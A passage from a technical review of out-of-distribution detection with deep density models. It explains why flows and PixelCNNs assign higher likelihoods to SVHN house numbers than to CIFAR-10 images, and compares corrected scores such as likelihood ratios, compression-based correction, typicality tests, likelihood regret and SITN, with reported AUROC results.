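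The true density of OOD images remains in dispute. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even the slightest Gaussian noise in the data makes the density positive at every input, so the supports (the sets of inputs with positive density) do overlap. This is correct, but a positive density can still be negligible. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 on pixel values from 0 to 1, and an image of a house number differs from even the closest possible normal photograph by 0.2 in each of its 3,072 values. The noise needed to turn that photograph into the house number then has a log-density about 600,000 nats below the peak of the noise distribution. With a true density that low, Zhang and colleagues' conclusion would hold in practice.

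Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that, if the supports are disjoint, the finite likelihoods seen in practice suggest that poor model fit is part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues concede that the assumption of disjoint supports cannot be tested. It is plausible for house numbers and animals, but much less so for a fraudulent payment that looks like an ordinary one or a scan with a barely visible tumour.

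The true distribution of real images is unknown, so Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, trained a VAE on CIFAR-10 and treated it as the true distribution. They then trained two other models on 80,000 samples from it. They produced outliers by setting half of the hidden code to zero, which moves the code towards the centre of its Gaussian and tends to raise the true density of the image. Both trained models also gave the outliers higher likelihoods than the ordinary samples, although one of them separated the two groups much less than the true density did. These higher likelihoods were correct, because the outliers had higher density under the true distribution.

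The experiment shows that reversals don't require estimation error, but a VAE gives positive density to every image, so it builds in the overlap that Zhang and colleagues deny for real data. Wang and colleagues also found that a plain multivariate Gaussian fitted to image pixels fails in much the same way as deep models. That result is consistent with both explanations, because a high-dimensional Gaussian has most of its mass in a thin shell and is also a very poor model of photographs.

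### Whether p(x) answers the right question

Li and colleagues mainly criticize detectors built from classifiers, because these measure uncertainty about labels or distance between learned features. They also criticize density models. A user wants the probability that x is OOD, which by Bayes' theorem depends on the ratio q(x)/p(x), but a density model supplies only p(x).

In one example, normal data follow a Gaussian centred at 0 and OOD data follow one centred at 2, both with standard deviation 1. The true density gives an AUROC of 0.855. A wrong model, centred at −1, gives 0.919, and moving the centre further left raises the AUROC toward the best possible value, 0.921. The wrong models do better because they give low values of x a higher likelihood, and OOD inputs seldom have low values.

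Zhang and colleagues had found the same effect with images. They took a flow trained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution and trained a second flow on 40,000 samples from it. The second flow fitted worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but it distinguished the samples from photographs of celebrities' faces with an AUROC of 0.98, against 0.96 for the true density. They regard this as a reason to doubt that the supports of real distributions overlap, because the effect can't occur when the supports are disjoint. Li and colleagues regard it as a defect of likelihood itself. They report that as they simplified the covariances of a density model of image features, its fit worsened and its OOD detection steadily improved.

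In the Gaussian example, the wrong model outperforms the true density only because the OOD data lie to the right. If they were centred at −2, a model centred far to the left would have an AUROC of about 0.08, while the true density would still have 0.855. If OOD data are equally likely to come from either side, q(x)/p(x) increases with the distance from 0, so the threshold on the true density is optimal again. Li and colleagues' criticism and the result of Järve and colleagues both follow from the likelihood ratio, but they assume different knowledge of q. Someone who knows where anomalies lie should use that knowledge, but without it, a deliberately wrong model may perform much worse than the true density.

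For discrete data, q(x) can't exceed 1, so the ratio q(x)/p(x) can't exceed 1/p(x). Li and colleagues' statement that nothing can generally be inferred about the ratio from p(x) is therefore slightly too strong for such data. The limit is informative for a record with both warning lights on, where it is about 2. It is too large to be useful for a typical CIFAR-10 image under a model that needs 3.46 bits per dimension, where it is around 2¹⁰⁶⁰⁰.

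Their best point is that low likelihood may not match what the user means by OOD. For example, training data might contain 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, with dogs and cats equally common overall. A model that captures the frequency of each breed gives a typical dog breed a hundredth of the probability of a typical cat breed. A threshold would flag dogs long before cats, even though a user looking for other animals considers both normal. Exact inference can help if someone decides that species is what matters and the model has a variable for it, because summing over the breeds then gives dogs and cats a probability of one half each.

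### How often real data meet the conditions

The impossibility results rely on OOD data chosen to defeat a given detector. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for practically any score computed from a single input, some other distribution produces the same distribution of scores as in-distribution data. For example, if p is a two-dimensional standard Gaussian, one can draw samples from it and flip the sign of the second coordinate whenever it differs from the sign of the first. The resulting points occupy only two of the four quadrants, but their densities under p are distributed as before, so a threshold on p(x) does no better than guessing. *GradPCA* (2025) includes a similar theorem for any OOD detector. Neither proof gives reason to think that such distributions are common in practice.

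*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) distinguishes uniform learnability, where one amount of training data suffices for every distribution under consideration, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount needed may depend on the distribution. OOD detection is often non-uniformly learnable even when it isn't uniformly learnable, which may be why detectors work in practice despite the impossibility theorems.

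Proofs can't establish how often a threshold on p(x) works, because their conditions involve quantities that are hard or impossible to observe: the distribution of future anomalies, the entropies of image datasets, and the true density of an image that has never occurred. Experiments can measure how often the ranking fails on particular pairs of datasets, but not on kinds of anomaly that nobody has collected.

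## Image experiments in which unfamiliar images score higher

Until 2018, most researchers expected a good density model to give unfamiliar images low likelihoods. Bishop's detector had worked on his own test data in 1994. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) suggests that this was either a coincidence or a benefit of his small inputs, which had 16 features, compared with the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. By 2018, flows and autoregressive models could compute exact likelihoods for such images, and Nalisnick and colleagues tested whether those likelihoods could distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

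### House numbers and handwritten digits

Their main test compared CIFAR-10, a collection of colour images of animals and vehicles, with SVHN (Street View House Numbers), a collection of colour close-ups of digits on buildings. The images in both are the same size. They trained Glow, a flow designed for images, on CIFAR-10 and then computed its likelihoods for test images from both collections.

The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers averaged 2.389, where lower means more likely. Over a whole image, the difference is about 3,300 bits in favour of the house numbers, which are unlike anything in the training data. Histograms showed that nearly the whole set of house numbers had shifted towards higher likelihoods, so a few extreme images did not cause the difference in averages.

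A flow trained on SVHN reached 2.057 bits per dimension on house numbers, about 1,000 bits per image better than the CIFAR-10 flow. The CIFAR-10 flow still gave house numbers far higher likelihoods than new CIFAR-10 images.

The same thing happened with grey images of 28 by 28 pixels. Glow trained on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, needed 2.958 bits per dimension for new clothing images and 1.833 for the handwritten digits of MNIST. A flow trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, also gave higher likelihoods to the house numbers of SVHN than to faces. After training on ImageNet, a large and varied photograph dataset, Glow gave much higher likelihoods to SVHN than to ImageNet images, and modestly higher ones to CIFAR-10 and the related CIFAR-100.

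The effect disappears when the training and test datasets are swapped. Glow trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 images lower likelihoods than house numbers, and Glow trained on MNIST gave clothing lower likelihoods than digits. Under the CIFAR-10 flow, a plain grey image needed only 0.589 bits per dimension, while images of random pixels needed 15.773. A model that treated all 256 values of each pixel as equally likely would need 8. A likelihood threshold therefore easily catches random pixels but lets the grey image through.

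Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same shift in PixelCNNs, which compute exact likelihoods, and in VAEs, which approximate them. Stopping early would not have helped, because images of house numbers scored higher throughout training. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows did not help either.

Two other groups found the effect at about the same time. *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) reported it for Glow on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and for models trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) reported it for PixelCNN++, a refined version of PixelCNN. PixelCNN++ had an AUROC of 0.158 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

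The AUROC is even lower for flows. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) reports 0.055 for Glow and 0.060 for RealNVP, an older flow of similar design. Flagging high likelihoods instead of low ones would raise Glow's AUROC to 0.945 on this pair. But a Glow trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10 scores 0.991 when flagging low likelihoods, so reversing the rule would reduce its AUROC to 0.009.

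### Variance and the second-order analysis

Nalisnick and colleagues separately examined the log-density of the code and the log-determinant, or volume term, which add up to the flow's log-likelihood. House numbers had slightly lower code densities than CIFAR-10 images, as one would hope, but much higher volume terms, so their log-likelihoods were higher overall. They then trained a version of Glow whose layers could shift values but not scale them by amounts that depend on the input, so the volume term was the same for every image. House numbers still scored higher, so differences in the volume term can't be the only cause.

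To explain the result for this constant-volume flow, they approximated log p(x) by a quadratic function around the average image. If the training data and the OOD data q have the same average image, the difference between their average log-likelihoods is approximately

E_q[log p] − E_train[log p] ≈ ½ Tr[H (Σ_q − Σ_train)]

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at the average image, which describes its curvature there. The Σ matrices are the covariances of the two datasets, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single variable, the right-hand side is half the curvature times the difference in variance, so the less varied data score higher wherever log p curves downwards. For example, a standard Gaussian has a curvature of −1, so inputs with the same mean and a variance of 0.5 score 0.25 nats higher on average than inputs with a variance of 1.

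For the constant-volume flow, the formula reduces to a weighted sum of variance differences over the three colour channels, with weights that can't be negative. Nalisnick and colleagues scaled pixel values to lie between 0 and 1 and added up the variances over all 1,024 pixel positions. The channel totals were 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10, and 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN. Because SVHN varies less in every channel, the formula predicts higher likelihoods for SVHN whatever weights the flow has learned. This fits the finding that neither longer training nor averaging several flows made a difference. The formula also explains why the effect occurs in only one direction, since swapping the datasets changes the sign of the predicted likelihood difference.

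A test of this idea moved pixel values towards mid-grey, which lowers the contrast but leaves the objects in place. The likelihoods of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images rose. Variance also predicts how the datasets rank by likelihood under the flow trained on ImageNet, where SVHN has the lowest variance and the highest likelihood.

The formula's quadratic approximation is accurate only near the average image, and few photographs look like that. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, point out that this approximation amounts to treating the whole model as a Gaussian. The derivation also assumes that pixels are uncorrelated, although neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar. The contrast experiment shows that low contrast raises likelihood, but it can't isolate variance as the reason, because moving all values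 towards grey also makes neighbouring pixels closer in value and so easier to predict from each other.

### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

Kirichenko and colleagues traced the high likelihoods to how well flows predict some pixels from others. Glow and RealNVP consist of coupling layers, which shift and scale half of the values using the unchanged other half. Large scale factors raise the likelihood through the volume term, but they also lower it by pushing the code away from the centre of the Gaussian. The net effect is an increase only when the shift has already cancelled most of each value, which requires the network to predict the changed pixels from the unchanged ones. If the remaining error is typically of size e, the best scale factor is about 1/e, so halving the error adds about one bit per value. On this simplified account, the gap of 1.1 bits per dimension between SVHN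 and CIFAR-10 would arise if the flow's errors were about half as large on SVHN.

In the usual design, the changed and unchanged pixels alternate in a checkerboard pattern, so each changed pixel has unchanged neighbours on all sides. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small RealNVP of this kind on images of clothing and found that it also predicted the missing pixels of handwritten digits well. Its scale factors were largest in plain backgrounds and large patches of one colour, where a pixel almost certainly matches its neighbours.

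Kirichenko and colleagues then replaced the checkerboard with a split between the top and bottom halves of the image, so that the network could no longer rely on adjacent pixels. The first layer predicted the bottom half poorly. The second and third layers reconstructed their halves almost perfectly, even for digits, which a network trained on clothing should not be able to complete. This happened because the first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer decoded it. They call this co-adaptation, and it lets a flow predict pixels accurately whether or not the image resembles its training data.

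If these two shortcuts cause the reversal, removing them should reduce it. Kirichenko and colleagues compared three RealNVP flows of identical size that differed only in how they divided the image:

| Division of the image | Trained on FashionMNIST, tested on MNIST | Trained on CelebA, tested on SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | Digits score higher | House numbers score higher |
| Top and bottom halves | Digits still score higher on average, but by less | House numbers still score higher on average, but by less |
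| Four quarters, each changed using the previous one | Clothing scores higher on average | House numbers score slightly higher |

In a second experiment, they kept the division fixed and passed the prediction network's information through a narrow layer. With 100, 50 or 10 units in that layer, the flow trained on clothing gave digits lower likelihoods than clothing. Narrowing the layer lowered the digits' likelihood without changing that of clothing. For the flow trained on faces, narrowing improved the ranking, but house numbers still scored slightly higher than faces. The shortcuts therefore account for much of the reversal on the grey images, but something else contributes on the colour ones.

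Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another, and the two separated completely, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the higher scores. The separation didn't extend to other data, though. A flow trained to favour CIFAR-10 over faces still gave house numbers (SVHN) about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10 images. Hendrycks and colleagues had more success with PixelCNN++ when they lowered the likelihood of a large and varied collection of images during training, which raised the AUROC for SVHN from 0.158 to 0.758.

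### Separating local from global structure

Coupling layers can't be the whole explanation, since PixelCNNs have none and fail too. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, tested the role of nearby pixels by comparing an ordinary PixelCNN with a local version that predicts each pixel from only the 24 earlier pixels within three rows and three columns of it. The local version's samples have plausible textures but no recognisable objects.

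The table gives their results in bits per dimension. KMNIST is a set of handwritten Japanese characters.

| Training data | Test data | Full model | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.78 | 2.89 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| FashionMNIST | KMNIST | 2.48 | 2.44 |

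The local model encodes house numbers in 1.12 fewer bits per dimension than CIFAR-10 images. Using the rest of the image lowers the CIFAR-10 figure by 0.13 bits and leaves the house-number figure unchanged. Global structure therefore shifts the ranking in the right direction, but by less than an eighth of the advantage that house numbers get from local structure. In the same table, faces score lower than CIFAR-10 images on average under both models, so that pair shows no reversal.

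The effect appears even with very little context. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh varied the window from one row and column to five. With the smallest window, just four neighbouring pixels, the model trained on clothing needed 3.17 bits per dimension for clothing and 1.54 for digits. Widening the window to two rows and columns improved the fit to both. Wider windows improved clothing slightly more, to 2.88, but made digits slightly worse, from 1.48 to 1.51. Longer-range structure is therefore more specific to the training data, which is what a detector needs, but it makes up only a small part of the likelihood.

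Another experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues shows that flows do learn some global structure. They took a RealNVP trained on faces and computed the codes of house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs. They then replaced the part of each code belonging to the central 10 by 10 pixels with random numbers and ran the flow backwards. The outer part of each image came back almost unchanged, and a face appeared in the middle. The flow gave house numbers higher likelihoods than faces even though it had learned to generate faces.

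These experiments identify which features of an image raise its likelihood, but they don't settle whether the higher likelihoods are errors. Images with easily predicted pixels also tend to have low entropy, so the results are compatible with both the entropy explanation and estimation error.

### Changing the distribution of the codes

Flows and VAEs usually assume that their codes follow a single standard Gaussian, called the prior. Kamoi and Kobayashi suspected that this choice of prior contributes to the problem when the data form separate clusters, such as trousers and shoes. A flow is continuous and invertible, so it can stretch a single cloud of codes but can't split it in two. Some density must remain in the gap between the clusters, where OOD inputs may lie.

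They first demonstrated this with two-dimensional points. The training data formed two clusters, and the OOD points lay between them. With a single Gaussian as the prior, the flow's average log-likelihood was −3.25 for points from the training distribution and −4.87 for the OOD points. With a mixture of two Gaussians, the OOD average fell to −40.11.

One experiment gave each class or cluster of training data its own component of a mixture prior, with the components far apart. Glow and a VAE were trained on only two FashionMNIST classes, trousers and sneakers. Changing the prior from one Gaussian to two lowered the average log-likelihood of MNIST digits from −1,372 to −2,680 for Glow and from −1,648 to −2,822 for the VAE. With two Gaussians, both models scored digits below clothing. The distance between the components strongly affected the scores for digits but barely changed those for clothing.

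The filled gap between clusters can't explain all of this. If it did, training on a single class, which leaves no second cluster, should largely remove the problem. Yet a Glow with a single Gaussian gave digits an average of −1,792 after training on trousers alone and −1,595 after training on sneakers alone, both far above the −2,680 obtained with two components. Kamoi and Kobayashi concluded that separating the training data in the code space also pushes the codes of unfamiliar images out of the dense regions.

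The method worked less well on harder data. With four clothing classes, the mixture reduced the reversal but did not remove it. Even a single CIFAR-10 class was too varied, so the experiment used one cluster of similar images from each of two classes. The mixture lowered the likelihoods of house-number images, but only slightly for Glow. All the experiments used small subsets because full datasets would have required many clusters. They show that the prior affects OOD likelihoods, but they don't provide a usable detector for varied photographs.

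### Later reproductions and the choice of dataset pairs

Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2021, but the main result still holds in recent work. In 2026, Kim and Yoon trained new Glow and ResFlow models and measured the AUROC of the plain likelihood on ten dataset pairs. ResFlow, unlike Glow, does not use coupling layers. The table shows nine of these pairs alongside the earlier figures.

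| Training data | OOD data | Glow, Kirichenko and colleagues | Glow, Kim and Yoon | ResFlow, Kim and Yoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.055 | 0.081 | 0.026 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | not tested | 0.094 | 0.028 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.064 | 0.129 | 0.016 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.133 | 0.736 | 0.880 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.529 | 0.514 | 0.635 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.691 | 0.741 | 0.582 |
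| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.997 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 |

The reversal with house numbers is as strong as before, and the ResFlow results show that it doesn't require coupling layers. The reversal with clothing and digits disappeared. Kim and Yoon list that pair among the well-known failures, but their own flows ranked most digits below clothing. They had enlarged the images to 32 by 32 pixels and copied the single grey channel three times to imitate colour. These changes may explain the difference, since densities depend on how the data are recorded, but their flows also differed from the earlier ones in design and training.

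The very well-replicated result for CIFAR-10 against SVHN is enough to refute the assumption that a well-trained density model always gives unfamiliar images lower likelihoods. But these dataset pairs cannot be used to estimate how often likelihood fails in practice. They are not a representative sample of the anomalies found there, because researchers kept returning to pairs already known to fail. The pairs are also not independent. In Kim and Yoon's results, all three AUROCs below 0.5 have SVHN as the OOD dataset, so they largely repeat a single observation about house numbers.

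The pairs also represent an unusual kind of anomaly, because every OOD image comes from a different collection with its own cameras, cropping and contrast. A faulty part on an assembly line or a tumour in a scan appears in an image that otherwise resembles the normal ones, so it may lack the large differences in local texture that dominate these experiments. A threshold could work better on such images because nothing raises the anomalies' scores, or worse because the anomaly changes few pixels.

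These experiments tested only neural networks, so they don't show whether probabilistic circuits fail in the same way. For any model, the most informative test would use inputs that are smoother or lower in contrast than the normal data, because a detector can score close to 1 on busier images and still fail on plainer ones.

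## Image experiments with corrected scores

A flow that assigns higher likelihood to house numbers than to photographs may still hold the information needed to tell them apart, so from 2019 on, researchers kept the density model and changed the score they computed from it. Most of these corrections are meant to cancel the higher log p(x) that plain, predictable images get. Some use only the model and normal data, while others add a compressor, a second model or a network trained on other images. Dataset pairs such as CIFAR-10/SVHN list the training data first and the OOD data second.

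### Subtracting the likelihood of a background model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, score each input by a log-likelihood ratio and flag low values:

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

The background model p₀ has the same architecture as p and is trained on a randomly corrupted version of the same data. Each value has a fixed chance, usually 10–20%, of changing to a different one. The corruption is meant to destroy shapes but preserve general statistics, such as how much of an image is black. Because the score is a ratio of densities, changing coordinates does not affect it.

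The correction assumes that every input has a background part and a meaningful part, that the two are independent, and that both models fit the background equally well. Suppose the background of a clothing image contributes −200 to the log-likelihood under both models, while the garment contributes −800 under p and −1,000 under p₀. For a handwritten digit, the background contributes −250 under both models, and the pen strokes contribute −300 under p and −310 under p₀. The plain log-likelihood under p is −1,000 for the clothing and −550 for the digit, so the digit wrongly looks more normal. The log-likelihood ratio is 200 for the clothing and 10 for the digit, so it correctly ranks the clothing as more normal.

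On FashionMNIST/MNIST, the plain likelihood of a PixelCNN++ had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of black pixels, and its AUROC was 0.089. The likelihood ratio raised the AUROC to 0.994. On CIFAR-10/SVHN, the ratio raised it from 0.095 to 0.930, although results varied across the ten training runs (standard error 0.042).

Ren and colleagues chose the damage rate and a penalty on large weights by testing on other OOD data. They used images of letters for the clothing model and grey versions of CIFAR-10 photographs for the CIFAR-10 model. So their main results depend on sample anomalies as well as a second model, though they report that the damage rate can also be tuned with simulated anomalies.

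The method was developed for a problem in genomics, where the anomalies are more realistic than house numbers. A laboratory that identifies bacteria from DNA will encounter uncatalogued species. Ren and colleagues trained a recurrent network on fragments of 250 DNA letters from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011. They tuned the background model on 60 classes discovered between 2011 and 2016, and tested on 60 discovered later. The plain likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C, which differs widely between bacteria, and reached an AUROC of 0.626. The ratio reached 0.755, compared with 0.697 for the best competing method, which used a classifier, but it still misranked about a quarter of the pairs of fragments from known and new classes. It did better on bacteria that were genetically further from the training classes.

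### Subtracting the compressed file size

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, replace the background model with an ordinary image compressor:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

L(x) is the size of the losslessly compressed image, and both terms are in bits per dimension. A high S marks an image as OOD. A compressor that stores an image in n bits implicitly assigns it a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, so S is again a likelihood ratio. The score relies on the compressor being a neutral reference, not biased toward any particular kind of content.

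A strong correlation between file size and likelihood motivated the corrected score. Across twelve datasets, ranging from single-colour images to random noise, the correlation was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, and between −0.75 and −0.78 for models trained on FashionMNIST. These correlations are so strong partly because the images vary so widely. In a more controlled test, Serrà and colleagues averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks, until each image had a single colour. The likelihood rose steadily as the images became simpler.

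File size alone does about as badly as likelihood on CIFAR-10/SVHN, with an AUROC of 0.077 against 0.083 for Glow. The two scores differ on CelebA, whose faces compress slightly better than CIFAR-10 photographs (AUROC 0.414) but get somewhat lower likelihoods from Glow (0.621). The subtraction uses this difference and reaches an AUROC of 0.863.

Results vary greatly with the compressor:

| Compressor, with Glow | CIFAR-10/SVHN | FashionMNIST/MNIST |
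|---|---|---|
| PNG | 0.787 | 0.841 |
| JPEG2000 | 0.974 | 0.493 |
| FLIF | 0.950 | 0.997 |

JPEG2000 worked best on the first pair but no better than guessing on the second. A user without sample anomalies couldn't have predicted this, although FLIF, the most modern of the three formats, did well on both.

Serrà and colleagues compared OOD images with the images the model was trained on, which inflates some of the smaller gains. Under Glow, new CIFAR-10 images, which are not OOD, already got an AUROC of 0.618, so the 0.736 for CIFAR-100 is less impressive than it looks.

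### Losses where the plain likelihood worked

A correction designed for simple OOD images may worsen detection when the OOD images are more complex than the normal ones. Kim and Yoon recomputed several scores with the same flows, including on dataset pairs where the plain likelihood was nearly perfect. With ResFlow on MNIST/FashionMNIST, the plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.979, the PNG correction 0.341 and the background ratio 0.087. With Glow on SVHN/CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell from 0.992 to 0.527 with the PNG correction and to 0.108 with the ratio. Kim and Yoon used a damage rate of 20% for every pair, whereas Ren and colleagues tuned theirs, which may explain part of the ratio's drop in AUROC.

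*Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) reports similar failures with VAEs. Plain likelihood from a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 separated random noise from photographs perfectly, but the PNG correction cut the AUROC to 0.032. The VAE needed only 1.86 more bits per dimension for noise than for photographs, while Glow needed 5.33 more. Noise can't be compressed, so its files are much larger, and subtracting the file size more than cancelled the VAE's small gap. The background ratio reached an AUROC of only 0.265 on CIFAR-10/SVHN. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a VAE smooths out individual pixels, which leaves little contrast between the two models in the ratio.

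The size correction gives inconsistent results even in similar experiments. On CelebA/SVHN, Kim and Yoon got 0.800 with ResFlow and 0.974 with Glow. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) got 0.077 with a more recent kind of flow, worse than the 0.179 from that flow's plain likelihood. Both teams used PNG on 32-by-32-pixel images, so the difference must come from the flows or details of the processing.

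### Typicality and batch size

The typicality test checks whether inputs belong to the typical set, so it flags unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. For a batch of M images, Nalisnick and colleagues compute

T = | (1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − H |

where H is the average of −log p over the training data. They draw many random batches from held-out normal images and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of T. The test adds no outside knowledge, but for M above 1 it assumes that all the images in a batch come from the same source.

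Averaging over a batch makes small shifts visible. Suppose the log-likelihoods of OOD images are spread like those of normal images but centred 1.5 standard deviations higher. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test detects about 14% of single images. The average of M images varies less by a factor of √M, so the detection rate is about 32% for batches of two and 98% for batches of ten. Glow showed a similar pattern, with false alarms on about 1–2% of normal batches:

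| Training data/OOD data | Batches of 2 flagged | Batches of 10 flagged | Batches of 25 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10/SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST/MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST/NotMNIST (letters) | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| ImageNet/CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

Large batches don't help if the average likelihoods coincide. On CIFAR-10/CIFAR-100, the test flagged only about 20% of batches of 150. For Glow trained on CelebA, the average likelihood of CIFAR-10 images was closer to H than that of new faces. Batches also do little to help detect isolated anomalies, since one fraudulent payment among 24 normal ones moves the average by only 1/25 of that payment's deviation.

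In their comparison with earlier work, Serrà and colleagues list typicality's AUROC as 0.420 on CIFAR-10/SVHN and 0.140 on FashionMNIST/MNIST. These numbers are actually the shares of two-image batches that the test flagged, and reading them as AUROCs makes the method look worse than guessing. Serrà and colleagues' own two-sided test on single images reached an AUROC of 0.845 on CIFAR-10/SVHN with Glow. Kim and Yoon got 0.887 with ResFlow but 0.493 with Glow.

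The two-sided test lowers the AUROC only slightly on dataset pairs where the plain likelihood already worked well. In Bomatter and colleagues' experiments, the AUROC fell from 0.980 to 0.954 on SVHN/CIFAR-10. The test does worse when OOD likelihoods fall in the middle of the normal range. On CIFAR-10/CelebA, the faces had likelihoods closer to the average than many CIFAR-10 photographs did, and the AUROC was 0.421. The test also flags normal images with plain backgrounds, because their likelihoods are unusually high.

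A variant for flows instead measures how far the code's length is from √d, the typical length in d dimensions. It scored 0.934 on CIFAR-10/SVHN with ResFlow. On MNIST/FashionMNIST it scored 0.006, while the plain likelihood scored 0.979.

### Density of states and local intrinsic dimension

Morningstar and colleagues' density-of-states method extends the two-sided idea to several statistics. It computes statistics s₁(x), s₂(x), … from the model, estimates how each is distributed over the training data, and adds up the log-densities:

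score(x) = log p̂₁(s₁(x)) + log p̂₂(s₂(x)) + …

A low score marks an image as OOD. The version for flows uses the log-likelihood, the log-density of the code and the log-determinant. Adding the three terms treats the statistics as independent, even though the log-likelihood is exactly the sum of the other two. The score can still rank images usefully.

Bomatter and colleagues reran the method on their own flows. On CIFAR-10/SVHN it reached an AUROC of 0.802, barely above the 0.790 of the single-image typicality test. The gain was larger on CelebA/SVHN, at 0.776 against 0.656. Where the plain likelihood had worked, the AUROC changed little, rising from 0.980 to 0.984 on SVHN/CIFAR-10 and falling from 0.999 to 0.997 on SVHN/CelebA. Like the typicality test, the method did poorly on faces under the CIFAR-10 model, where its AUROC was 0.432.

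Kamkari and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, add a measure of volume to the likelihood. The local intrinsic dimension of an image is roughly the number of independent directions in which it can vary noticeably under the model. In a flow one can estimate it from the matrix of derivatives of the image with respect to the code, by counting the directions that this matrix doesn't shrink almost to nothing. The detector accepts an image only if both the likelihood and the dimension are high enough:

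accept x if log p(x) > τ₁ and LID(x) > τ₂

The method assumes that an OOD image with a high density lies in a region so thin that it holds almost no probability. An image of a house number might then pass the first condition and fail the second. The method needs no outside data, but for a CIFAR-10 image the matrix has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns. Bomatter and colleagues point out that building it is feasible for Glow but takes far too much computation for the most expressive recent flows. Neither they nor Kim and Yoon included the method in their comparisons, so its accuracy can't be compared directly with that of the other scores.

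### Likelihood regret

Xiao and colleagues designed a score specifically for VAEs. Likelihood regret is the amount by which the lower bound on log p(x) improves when one optimizes the encoder's distribution of codes for a single image and keeps the decoder fixed:

LR(x) = (bound with the best distribution for x) − (bound with the encoder's original distribution)

A high regret indicates an OOD image, assuming the encoder is nearly optimal for images like those it was trained on and poor for others.

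The exact likelihood cancels out of this score, which Xiao and colleagues describe as a log-ratio of likelihoods. The bound equals log p(x) minus the encoder's error, and log p(x) depends only on the decoder and the distribution of codes, which don't change during the optimization. For example, if the encoder's error falls from 5 to 1, the regret is 4 whatever the value of log p(x). The score therefore measures an error of approximate inference. Inference in a circuit is exact, so this version of regret would always be zero.

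On CIFAR-10/SVHN, regret raised the AUROC from 0.193 to 0.875, and on FashionMNIST/MNIST from 0.201 to 0.988. On random noise, it scored 0.994, slightly below the 1.000 of the CIFAR-10 model's plain likelihood. Faces remained difficult, with an AUROC of 0.714. Restricting the optimization to the encoder is essential. When Xiao and colleagues let the decoder adapt too, the VAE could fit any single image well, and the AUROC on CIFAR-10/SVHN dropped to 0.195. The optimization takes up to about 0.3 seconds per image.

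Another way to use a model's uncertainty is to train several models and score each input by the mean of their log-likelihoods minus the variance. *WAIC, but Why?* reported an AUROC of 1.000 for this score on CIFAR-10/SVHN. Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the result, and Bomatter and colleagues got 0.332 with five flows, because the variance was about the same for photographs and house numbers.

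### Testing the code for leftover structure

Bomatter and colleagues do not use the likelihood. They use a continuous normalizing flow, which moves an image gradually to its code along a path set by a neural network. If the flow is perfect, the code of a random normal image consists of 3,072 independent draws from a standard Gaussian, so a single image provides a large sample for a statistical test.

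Their method, Signal in the Noise (SITN), computes two statistics from the code z. The first is the Anderson–Darling statistic, which compares the sorted values of the code with those expected from a bell curve:

A = −D − (1/D) Σ (2i − 1) [ln Φ(z₍ᵢ₎) + ln(1 − Φ(z₍D+1−i₎))]

D is the number of values, z₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian draw is below z. The second statistic measures patterns in the order of the values. To compute it, SITN splits the code into frequencies and divides the standard deviation of their strengths by their mean. The result is about 1 for pure noise and higher if a pattern concentrates the strength in a few frequencies. For each statistic, SITN finds the share of held-out normal images with a lower value, then uses the larger share as the score.

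These tests catch codes that a test of density misses, such as one whose values all equal 1.

| Training data/OOD data | Plain likelihood | PNG correction | Typicality | Density of states | SITN |
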